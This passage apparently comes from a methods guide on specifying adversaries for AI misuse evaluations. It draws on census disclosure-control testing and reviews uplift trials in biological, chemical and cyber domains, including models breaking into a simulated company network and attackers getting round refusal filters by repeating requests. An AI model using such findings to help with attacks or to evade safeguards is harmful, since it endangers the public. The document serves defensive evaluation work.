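AI evaluators should make the same calculation whenever nobody in a test succeeds. They should count only the people who tried the route in question, so they need to record what each participant attempted. A limit of 15% is not reassuring for a catastrophic harm, and recruiting a few dozen more people won't lower it enough to make it so.

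### What ONS changed for 2021

For the 2021 census, ONS let people build their own tables online. This made differencing much easier, so swapping alone was no longer enough. ONS changed the recorded location of 7% to 10% of households and added two more protections.

The first was the cell key method, which makes small random changes to counts. Each person's record has a permanent random number. When someone requests a table, software adds up the random numbers for everyone in each cell, then uses the sum and the count to look up a small adjustment. The same group of people always gets the same adjustment, so nobody can average the changes away by requesting the table repeatedly. The method alters about 14% of the counts in a typical table, and small counts more often than large ones.

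If the method independently changes a share *r* of the cells in each of two tables, it affects 1 − (1 − *r*)² of the differences between them. For *r* = 14%, that is 26%. The other differences remain exact, although some involve swapped households. The UK Statistics Authority's *Transparency of SDC methods and parameters* (2021), a paper on the plans for the census, considers whether an intruder could work out the adjustments and remove them. An ONS researcher found that this was possible for some small tables but took sustained effort and coding skill. The paper concludes that few people would have the motive or the resources to do this. Coding assistants have since made such skill easier to come by, so ONS has good reason to repeat the test.

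The other new protection was a set of automatic rules that block a table for areas where it would be too sparse. For example, users can combine at most four variables for the smallest areas, and a table can't have more cells than people.

ONS never published the 2011 swapping rate, partly because a reader who knew that ONS had swapped 10% of households might conclude that any apparent disclosure had a 90% chance of being real. That figure would be far too high for the most unusual households, because ONS set out to swap every household it had classed as risky. For 2021 it published a range for the rate but not the exact criteria for choosing households. An AI developer specifying an adversary should state what the misuser knows about the safeguards, since someone who knows how a filter works may need far fewer attempts to get past it.

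ONS recruited friendly intruders again to test the planned 2021 tables. According to its 2024 comparison of protection methods, the intruders' average confidence in a claim was 74%, and they were completely certain of some claims, even though they knew the data were protected. The comparison doesn't give the share of claims that were correct, so it can't show whether the 2021 tables did better than the 2011 tables.

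### Current guidance and its pass marks

The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) advises producers of official statistics to consider an intruder test before releasing microdata, weighing the sensitivity of the data against the cost of testing. It calls for more protection if volunteers can correctly identify people and learn new facts about them within a set time. Its risk assessment for microdata covers only what a motivated intruder could find out, not whether one exists, much as Marsh and colleagues assumed that somebody would try.

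The Government Analysis Function's companion guidance on tables still aims for enough uncertainty in most cases rather than zero risk. It says agencies often use intruder tests when someone requests a particular figure under freedom of information law, as the ProLife Alliance did.

ONS gives more detailed instructions for files that anyone can download. An organisation can ask a few volunteers to spend about half a day trying to identify people in the file, or hire outside experts, such as a university team. It may give the experts a list of people in the file to test what an intruder with response knowledge could do. Volunteers record how confident they are in each claimed identification and which variables they used, and the organisation never tells them whether they were right.

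An invented example shows how the results might guide a release. In the first test, volunteers make seven claims, all wrong. The organisation decides it may have protected the file too heavily, and replaces four age bands with eight. In a second test, three claims are correct and 28 are wrong, including those the volunteers were most confident about, which gives a precision of about 10%. The organisation then checks which combinations of variables the volunteers relied on, and publishes the file.

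The guidance states that there are no fixed rules for how many correct claims are too many, but it advises that a large percentage should be wrong and that nobody should be able to make a correct claim with near certainty. The 2011 tables, with about 45% of claims correct, would probably have failed that standard. The comparison is a little unfair, because a correct match in a downloadable file reveals more: each record has many more details about a person than a table cell does.

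ONS's documents also differ on how to interpret an intruder's confident mistake. The guidance on open files treats it as a sign that the protection works, because the intruder has been fooled. The 2024 comparison treats it as a problem, because people who wrongly believe they have found themselves or a neighbour may stop trusting the census. Both views are reasonable and concern different harms. Swapping can make an intruder's claim false without making the intruder doubt it, so it does little about Duncan and Lambert's malicious outsider, who doesn't mind being wrong.

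ONS therefore suggests that analysts may prefer to remove every count below ten and round the rest to the nearest five for especially sensitive subjects, such as religion or sexual orientation, so that readers see no small counts in which they might recognise someone. However, when ONS tried this on a table with five variables, it changed over 80% of the counts and added about ten times as much error as the cell key method alone.

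## Choosing participants and comparison groups for AI uplift studies

An uplift study needs a control group, so researchers have to decide both whom to recruit and what to give the participants who work without the model. ONS could judge its recruited intruders without a control group because it could check every claim against the census forms.

In 2024, RAND compared 15 teams planning a biological attack, and OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students. According to Gupta and colleagues, neither trial found a statistically significant effect. Several trials published in 2026 are larger or much longer, and their results differ widely.

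### Who counts as a novice

For their July 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues adapted their rule that participants should have some college education but no relevant degree, setting different course requirements for each domain. They also excluded people with experience equivalent to a degree. Participants in the chemical group needed a course in chemistry or a related subject, those in the biological group needed one in a subject such as microbiology or genetics (ecology and anatomy didn't count), and those in the radiological group needed one that covered radiation. The nuclear group had no minimum and a maximum of two courses in nuclear science, because its scenario was about smuggling, which a physics course does little to prepare someone for.

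Gupta and colleagues left out people with no training because they thought such people couldn't act on a model's instructions. They left out experts partly because safety frameworks focus on people whom a model newly enables, which is a reasonable choice of adversary. They also argued that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This argument is wrong for a study with a control group, because experts in both groups would have the same ability and the comparison would cancel it out. If experts score 80% without a model and 85% with it, the measured uplift is only the five-point difference.

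Active Site, the non-profit behind the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, instead defined novices by practical experience, accepting adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on work in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The trial was open to both a biology graduate who had barely worked in a laboratory and a philosophy student who had never taken a science course, but the philosophy student could not have joined Gupta and colleagues' biological group. A result for novices in one study may therefore not hold for novices in the other.

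Researchers can avoid relying on a single cut-off by recruiting people at several skill levels. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that did this and gave half of its 157 participants access to AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by five. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, and most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that novices gain more.

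Smaller studies can match participants before assigning them to groups. *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 people mainly by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission), then gave a coding agent to one randomly chosen person in each pair. With only 20 people in each group, random assignment without pairing could easily have put most of the skilled people in one group.

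### Time, teamwork and pay

Participants in Gupta and colleagues' study spent six hours on a plan, and some spent four more revising it. Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours. The length of a study can change the measured uplift even if the model's effect stays the same. Suppose people finish a task at a constant rate, after an average of 100 hours without a model and 50 hours with one:

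| Length of study | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10% | 18% | 1.9 |
| 50 hours | 39% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 200 hours | 86% | 98% | 1.1 |

The model halves the time needed in every row, but a long study would find almost no uplift in the final success rate. Evaluators should therefore set the time limit to match the adversary's and report how quickly people succeed. Speed matters more to someone who expects the police to find them within a month than to someone with no deadline.

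Participants in both studies worked alone. A group can divide the work and fill gaps in its members' skills. If one person in ten has a necessary skill, a random group of four has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including at least one person who has it, and a carefully chosen group should have a better chance. Studying teams takes more participants, though, because each team provides only one result. Expert teams are also harder to recruit than novices, according to METR's lessons from the Active Site trial (2026).

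How participants are paid affects how hard they try. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, a project of Scale AI and SecureBio, most people doing written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. Without that reward, the control group had little reason to cheat by using a model, but all of these participants also had less reason to persist with a hard question.

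### Access to models and skill in using them

Active Site gave all participants four hours of training in the use of language models before assigning them to groups, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups. Even so, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a failed experiment. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, but those who were struggling may have asked for more help, so better use might still have helped.

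Most of the researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should receive training or already know the tools. Such a test may also require a model without safeguards. In RAND's trial, the safeguards stayed on, and half of the participants with AI encountered refusals. To represent a persistent adversary with technical help, evaluators could pair each novice with someone skilled at prompting.

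The model can also change during a long trial. METR counted four new frontier models released while Active Site's trial was running. Active Site gave participants new models from its three chosen companies, much as a real user would switch to a better product, so its result describes a changing set of models rather than any one of them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, lists fixing the model version as one possible remedy. This makes the result easier to interpret but more likely to be out of date by the time it is published.

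### Creating a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, call their method the Threshold Exceedance Criteria. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and obtained 527 usable participants. In each of the four domains they formed three groups of 35 to 49 people with similar experience of language models:

- **Control.** They planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine.
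- **Model from the start.** They planned for six hours with the model.
- **Crossover.** They planned for six hours without the model, then revised their plans with it for four hours on a second day.

Every participant received a scenario with a target, a type of weapon, a budget and a one-page profile of the attacker. The attacker's aim was to cause at least 100 casualties in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, and to obtain material for a weapon and move it across a border in the nuclear scenario. Participants then planned each remaining stage, from acquiring resources to avoiding detection.

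The study measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is how much better people's plans were when they created them with the model, compared with all the plans that people created without it. Revisionist uplift is how much the crossover group's plans improved between the first and second versions. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day might have come from four more hours of work and a chance to think, rather than from the model.

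Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Most technical reviewers had or were completing doctorates in the relevant science, and operational reviewers knew about terrorism, organised crime or security work. Two reviewers of each type scored every plan, and an extra reviewer joined when their scores were far apart. Reviewers scored each stage separately, assuming the earlier stages had succeeded. The technical reviewers rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and both groups estimated the chances of success as percentages.

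Under the main rule, a model gives material uplift if at least one of these measures passes two tests:

1. The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons.
2. The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range, so one point on a ten-point range or ten percentage points on a probability.

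The measure must pass both tests for creating plans and for revising them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. They found none in the biological or nuclear domains. In the chemical domain, the model improved revised plans on operational measures but gave no technical uplift. They added training data aimed at the radiological weakness and updated the content filter before repeating the test.

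The written account of the radiological result mentions significant generative uplift but doesn't describe the revisionist uplift that the rule also requires. Technical reviewers gave radiological plans an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon if people had used the model from the start, and 17% if they had used it only to revise. There is therefore clearer evidence that the model helped people create such plans than that it helped people improve them.

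Requiring both kinds of uplift protects against false alarms, but an attacker needs only one. A model that greatly helped people starting from nothing, but did little for those who already had a plan, would pass as safe. The ten-point requirement can also miss important uplift. If a bottleneck stage's chance of success rises from 1% to 9%, the whole plan becomes nine times as likely to succeed, but the increase is too small to count. A rise from 80% to 90% does count, although it makes the plan only one-eighth more likely to succeed.

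One of Gupta and colleagues' supporting criteria was whether the model's instruction matched or exceeded that of an expert teacher. Experts judged that it did in 19% of assisted biological plans and 69% of chemical ones, both above the study's 10% threshold. These results show that the model could instruct well, but they don't show that people couldn't have found equivalent help elsewhere.

Another criterion compares the plans' estimated chances of success with the record of real plots. Three of 42 recorded radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, so the threshold for delivery was 7%. The assisted plans' estimated chance averaged 23%. This comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because it includes only assisted plans. The reviewers may also have overestimated the plans' chances. They gave the radiological plans an average 21% chance of causing mass casualties, although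 none of the 42 real plots had caused 100 casualties.

### Missing a dangerous effect

Vaccaro and colleagues think safety researchers should worry more about missing a dangerous effect than about raising a false alarm. They recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks, and suggest reporting results with and without them.

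In a typical domain, Gupta and colleagues compared about 45 plans created with the model to about 92 created without it. If a model raised scores by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, a rough calculation suggests that a single test at the 5% level would detect it about 78% of the time with samples of this size. After a Bonferroni correction for 25 comparisons, each test would detect it only about 37% of the time. The requirement to show revisionist uplift as well could only make detection less likely.

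*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with ten people, concludes that statistical tests make little sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe in detail how a model changes what people do. It says regulators and designers weren't using such studies to make yes-or-no decisions. But Gupta and colleagues did use their result to decide whether to change a model before wider release. A developer in that position needs a threshold, and can still use detailed observation to find out where the help came from.

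When a result isn't statistically significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Such a result may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference.

### Written tests and laboratory work

In Active Site's trial, 153 participants attempted five harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The completion rate for the three core tasks was 5.2% with models and 6.6% with only the internet, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

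The trial was less sensitive than planned because so few people succeeded. Active Site had assumed success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known. The respondents' average forecasts were also too high, at 12% without models and 27% with them. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

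Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. People with models also got further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

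Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Fifty-seven novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI models and just over 17% with them, roughly 3.4 times as high. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The difference between odds and probability matters more when the control group does well. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gives the result of the protocol-writing study as 4.7 times the odds, which CSIS cited as "almost five times more likely". If 40% of the control group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 76% with AI, which is less than twice the control group's rate.

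Zhang and colleagues also had few participants for most of their task sets. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which made up six of the eight sets, and alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, and only they were randomly assigned to groups. Alternating is a sensible way to allow for differences between people, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general.

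Several differences between the studies could explain why models helped more with written tasks:

- **Physical skill.** A written answer can be correct without anyone handling cells or equipment. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because novices learn manual techniques better by watching them.
- **Feedback.** Laboratory participants could see that something had failed and try again as often as they liked, so the control group could learn without a model. Zhang and colleagues' control group improved little over time.
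- **Errors.** One wrong step can ruin an experiment. The models often gave Active Site's participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and novices had trouble noticing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, even people who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45% accuracy with models.
- **Choice of task.** Zhang and colleagues used questions that few unaided novices could answer, which left plenty of room for improvement. Over half of Active Site's control group succeeded at cell culture, so no model could have doubled that rate.

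People who already have practical skill might gain more from a model than the laboratory trial suggests, but the trial included no such people.

### What the control group may use

In its early trials of attack planning, Anthropic compared its model with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. That was a natural choice when few people used chatbots. Researchers now have to work hard to create a control group without AI. Active Site blocked language models on participants' devices and on its network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

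If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as everyone else, the study measures only part of the effect:

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

A true uplift of 20 points appears as 19 when *c* is 5% and as 12 when *c* is 40%. Letting participants work at home would therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

Even without any cheating, a new model's measured uplift can depend on whether the comparison group has an older model or only the internet. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than six people with only the internet. Ten people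 using an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, 2.3 more than the Mythos Preview group.

Ten people using the even older Opus 4.5, however, had averaged 5.6, which is better than the Opus 4.6 group. They had four days to do the work instead of three, and groups of ten are small, so the difference may have nothing to do with the models. Mythos Preview working as an agent without a human partner averaged 4.0 over five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it, so people added little to what the model could do alone on this written task.

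Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They also propose a synergy ratio, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the better of the other two results. A ratio of about one, combined with high uplift, suggests that the user is mostly passing on the model's work. The user's skill then matters less when specifying the adversary, at least until the work moves into a laboratory.

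Invented figures show how much a developer could change its conclusion by choosing a different control group. Suppose 35% of novices succeed with a new model:

| What the control group may use | Control group's success rate | Uplift in percentage points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | 10% | 25 | 3.5 |
| An older hosted model | 25% | 10 | 1.4 |
| The best open-weight model | 30% | 5 | 1.2 |

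The comparison with web search estimates how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do. It is useful to a government planning its defences, but it represents an adversary who avoids AI tools that over a billion people use. The comparison with an open-weight model estimates what the model being evaluated adds for someone who already has the best open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. A comparison with an older hosted model falls between the two, because the developer can still tighten that model's filters or retire it. Studies should test the older model with the safeguards an adversary would face.

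A developer deciding whether to release a model should include at least the first and last of these groups. If it compared the model only with the latest alternative, it could miss the growing total danger that Wallace and colleagues described. If it compared the model only with web search, it might withhold a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have.

The information a control group receives matters as much as its software. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the scientific paper that described the key method. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, so the models' usual advantage disappeared. These scores need some caution because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the task's instructions. But the result fits the counterfactual baseline from the census work: a model adds little for an adversary who already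 has the key document, compared with one who would never have found it.

### How well volunteers represent malicious actors

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they rely on law-abiding people who answer advertisements. Most of the studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) notes that Anthropic hired participants for one trial through two contracting firms. People recruited in these ways may be more conscientious or less committed than the average attacker, but no study has measured the difference.

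Gupta and colleagues tried to supply a motive by giving participants the attacker's life history and reasons for the attack. Such a profile gives participants a goal, which makes their plans easier to compare, but it can't make them care whether the plan would work. Paying them for better results might motivate them more. Researchers could randomly assign bonuses of different sizes, and if larger bonuses barely changed the results, a lack of motive would be less of a concern.

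Persistence is harder to reproduce, and a model may change it. In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each simulated attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. A study that pays everyone to keep working could hide the effect on motivation. Suppose that 80% of unaided novices would give up early, compared with 40% of those with a model, and that 10% of the people who continue in either group succeed. The model would raise the success rate from 2% to 6% in real life, but in a study where nobody gives up, both groups would succeed 10% of the time and the model would appear to have no effect.

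Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, and Gupta and colleagues assigned facilitators who checked on people during the day. High attendance and check-ins produce better data, but they also remove a common reason for failure, which is that people give up. Researchers could run a second version in which participants can stop whenever they like without losing pay, and compare how many stop with and without the model.

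An attacker also has to keep the project secret. Active Site imitated one effect of secrecy by forbidding participants to post questions online or send messages, so they couldn't ask an expert for help. But it supplied a laboratory and materials, which removed the obstacles that the Frontier Model Forum described. Those obstacles would lower success rates in both groups, but isolation could make a model more valuable, because the model can replace a knowledgeable friend whom the attacker is afraid to ask. If the model runs on a hosted service, though, the provider may notice the questions.

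Volunteers and attackers probably differ in their skill with models too. A volunteer has a few hours of training, while an attacker can practise for months and copy published methods. METR says trials may underestimate real-world capability for this reason, and because outside developers can take months to build useful tools around a new model. An attacker could also be worse than a student at using chatbots, so evaluators should recruit people with varied experience and report results separately for each level of experience.

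There are good reasons to study both novices and experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts matter more for catastrophic risk and will reach dangerous capability first. That is plausible, because experts have fewer steps left to overcome. But there are far more novices, so a small rise in their success rate could add many potential attackers. Trials with experts are still tiny. Anthropic's protocol trial compared six people with twelve, and a trial of that size has a 95% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large.

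The table describes the adversary in each of the main 2026 studies. For RAND's trial, the entries follow its published summary.

| Study | Adversary specified | Unstated or outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Lone extremist with $7,500 and some relevant college education, or a nuclear smuggler with $75,000; motive and target given | How long the attacker has, number of attempts, use of other AI models, ability to carry out the plan |
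| Hong and colleagues | Person working alone with at most two weeks of laboratory experience, 156 hours, a full laboratory and models without safety classifiers | Motive, budget, secrecy, how the person gets a laboratory and materials |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology novice with several hosted models, safeguards on and up to 13 hours for a task | Motive, budget, helpers, practical skill, what the person does with the answers |
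| Aguirre and colleagues | Attackers below expert level, in several skill tiers, with leading models that sometimes refuse | Motive, budget, time limit, fear of detection |
| Anthropic's protocol trial | Biologist with a doctorate but no weapons expertise, 16 hours and a model that doesn't refuse | Motive, budget, colleagues, laboratory access, ability to carry out the protocol |

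## Writing, checking and renewing the specification

An adversary specification can fit on one page. Elliot and Dale's headings for describing an intruder are a good start, but an AI evaluator also has to cover the model, its safeguards and the number of attempts. Evaluators should fill in a separate copy of this form for each adversary they consider:

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Goal | What the adversary wants, and why |
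| Skill | Qualifications, years of practice and recent hands-on experience in each relevant field |
| Other resources | Helpers, equipment, materials, data, and any access to the target at the start |
| Model access and safeguards | Exact version, hosted or downloaded, which safeguards are on, and what the adversary knows about them |
| Time | Hours of work, and any deadline |
| Budget | Money for computing, tools and materials, at prices on a stated date |
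| Attempts | Separate limits for queries to the model and for tries in the real world |
| Routes | Methods the testers allow, methods they exclude, and the reason for each exclusion |
| Baseline | What the same adversary could do without this model, including with other models |
| Success criterion | The result that counts, and how much success would change the decision |
| Evidence | For each entry, whether it rests on a measurement, a documented case, an expert's judgement or a guess |
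| Review date | A date, the events that would bring it forward, and the person responsible |

Another team should be able to repeat the test from the form alone. To specify skill in cyberattacks, evaluators could borrow the levels in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At the lowest of these levels, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has a technical background but little knowledge of security. An apprentice has roughly one to three years' experience of cybersecurity, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert more than ten. Years of experience are a crude measure of skill, but a recruiter can check them.

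Evaluators can use a guess as long as they label it. The label matters because a single guess can determine the result, as Marsh and colleagues' figure for verification did.

### The form filled in for a cyber range

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI followed many standard defensive practices in building it and, unlike in its earlier ranges, didn't plant a way in for the models to find.

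The entries below are reconstructed from AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and two news accounts, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Entry | Zero Energy test | Evidence or origin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Break into a research company's network | AISI's design |
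| Skill | No human help during a run; an operator would only have to set up the model and give it a goal | AISI's design; the operator's role is an inference |
| Other resources | More access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login credentials and no internet | Setup error for the extra access; AISI's design for the rest |
| Model access and safeguards | GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, both with cyber safeguards off | AISI's design |
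| Time | Median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra | Measurement |
| Budget | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra | AISI's estimate of model costs |
| Attempts | 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra; 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, plus a run that an unrelated fault cut short | Measurement |
| Routes | Included: any route the model could find in the network. Excluded: cloud systems, deceiving real staff, evading an active security team | AISI's design |
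| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in July, failed every attempt | Measurement |
| Success criterion | The model compromises the network without human help | AISI's design |
| Review date | Mid-March 2027 at the latest | Suggestion, based on METR's doubling time |

The time and budget entries record what the successful runs used. A specification also needs limits on both, which matter most when a model fails. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more compute or different prompts. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study of seven models, found that each doubling of compute improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

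If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least 78%, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12)). But every run was on the same network, so the test is a sample of one for estimating how many companies the model could break into. If Zero Energy has one unusual weakness, the model may have found that same weakness in all 12 runs.

The setup error changed the adversary by giving the models extra access. They started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network, so the test can't show whether they could have got in from outside. Comparing the finished range with a written entry for starting access might have revealed the mistake before the first run.

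### Who the result describes

The result applies to someone who has the model without its cyber safeguards, has a foothold in the target's network, can spend a few hundred dollars and faces no active security team. A state that had stolen the model's weights or a dishonest employee of the developer could be in that position. Neither would need much hacking skill, because the models worked without human help. OpenAI also gives approved security specialists a version that refuses fewer cyber requests. A specialist who misused it would fit this description less closely, because OpenAI monitors that version.

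An ordinary subscriber has to get past the safeguards, and the test does not measure how often that happens. It also leaves out anyone who has to avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 52% on evasion challenges, barely above the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On other types of challenge, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time.

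Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the same model beat AISI's hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and AISI's models began with a foothold in the network. If both organisations published a completed form, readers could see which differences might explain the results.

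AISI regards its result as supporting the "Critical" cybersecurity rating of both models. OpenAI defines that rating partly by novel "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets. AISI's test is good evidence of novelty, since the models did original security research and built their own tools. It is weaker evidence that the attacks were end-to-end, because the extra access may have let the models skip the start of the attack.

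Further tests could each change one part of the specification:

| Change | Actor it would cover |
|---|---|
| Start outside the network | A criminal or spy with no foothold |
| Use ordinary accounts with safeguards on | A persistent subscriber |
| Add defenders who can detect and stop the attack | Someone targeting a company with a security team |
| Use several networks, some larger and with cloud systems | Someone who can choose among many companies |
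| Use the best open-weight model | Anyone able to download and run it |
| Have novices and professionals direct the model | People at each level of skill |

According to Thesis9, AISI plans to test an outside start and an existing foothold separately in the next version of the range. It also plans to test other developers' models, which would improve the baseline.

### Finding the entry that decides the conclusion

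A capability test measures how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has the model's help. To estimate the harm from a release, a developer also has to consider how many people might attack and how many of them could get that help:

expected successes = actors × chance of attempt × chance of access × chance of success

The figures in this example are invented. A developer thinks that 2,000 people fit its specification and that 1% of them will attempt an attack each year. It also thinks that 4% of those attackers will get past the safeguards, and that half of those who do will succeed. The expected number of successes is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.4 a year. The developer decided beforehand to release the model only if this number was below one.

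The table changes one entry at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

| Entry | Central value | Range considered | Expected successes a year | Value at which they reach one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 0.2–0.8 | 5,000 |
| Chance of attempt | 1% | 0.5%–2% | 0.2–0.8 | 2.5% |
| Chance of access | 4% | 1%–100% | 0.1–10 | 10% |
| Chance of success | 50% | 10%–100% | 0.08–0.8 | Impossible (125%) |

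The conclusion depends on the chance of access. If the safeguards stop fewer than 90% of the people who try, the developer shouldn't release the model. The chance of success can't change the decision by itself, because even a model that never failed would produce only 0.8 successes a year. This developer would therefore learn more from testing its safeguards than from running another capability test.

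The last column is useful because people may dispute the ranges. A reader who thinks the chance of an attempt could be 3% would reject the release for that reason alone.

Changing one entry at a time can also miss changes that happen together. For example, publicity about a powerful model might double both the number of actors and their chance of attempting an attack, which would raise the expected number of successes from 0.4 to 1.6 a year. Even an expected number below one can leave a considerable chance of a success. At 0.4 a year, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 33% (1 − e^−0.4), if successes are independent.

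The total also includes attacks that would have succeeded without the model. If a tenth of the people who got access would have succeeded anyway, the model would add 0.32 successes a year (2,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.4).

A refusal rate can understate an adversary's chance of access, because the adversary can try more than once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards. Using the remaining 8.5% as the chance of access in the invented example gives 0.85 successes a year, which is still acceptable. But someone who made 20 independent requests would have an 83% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.915²⁰), which would raise the total to 8.3.

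That calculation probably overstates access, because an attack needs more than one answer and the developer may block the account. A better test would give recruited attackers ordinary accounts, a budget and a deadline, and record how many get enough help to finish a harmless proxy task.

### When a specification expires

Between April and December 2026, AISI's results made several assumptions that an evaluator could reasonably have held at the start of the year out of date. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimated that the task would take a human expert about 20 hours.

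AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that no model had completed before. An evaluator who recorded only the model's name would not have known that the April result was out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it.

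METR has measured a similar pace on mostly software tasks. It uses a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

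A doubling time *T* gives a rough way to set a review date. If evaluators are willing to let time horizons grow by a factor *g* before they look again, they should review the specification after

*T* × log₂ *g*

With *g* = 2 and METR's estimate, the interval is 3.6 months, which gives the mid-March date in the form. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual reviews.

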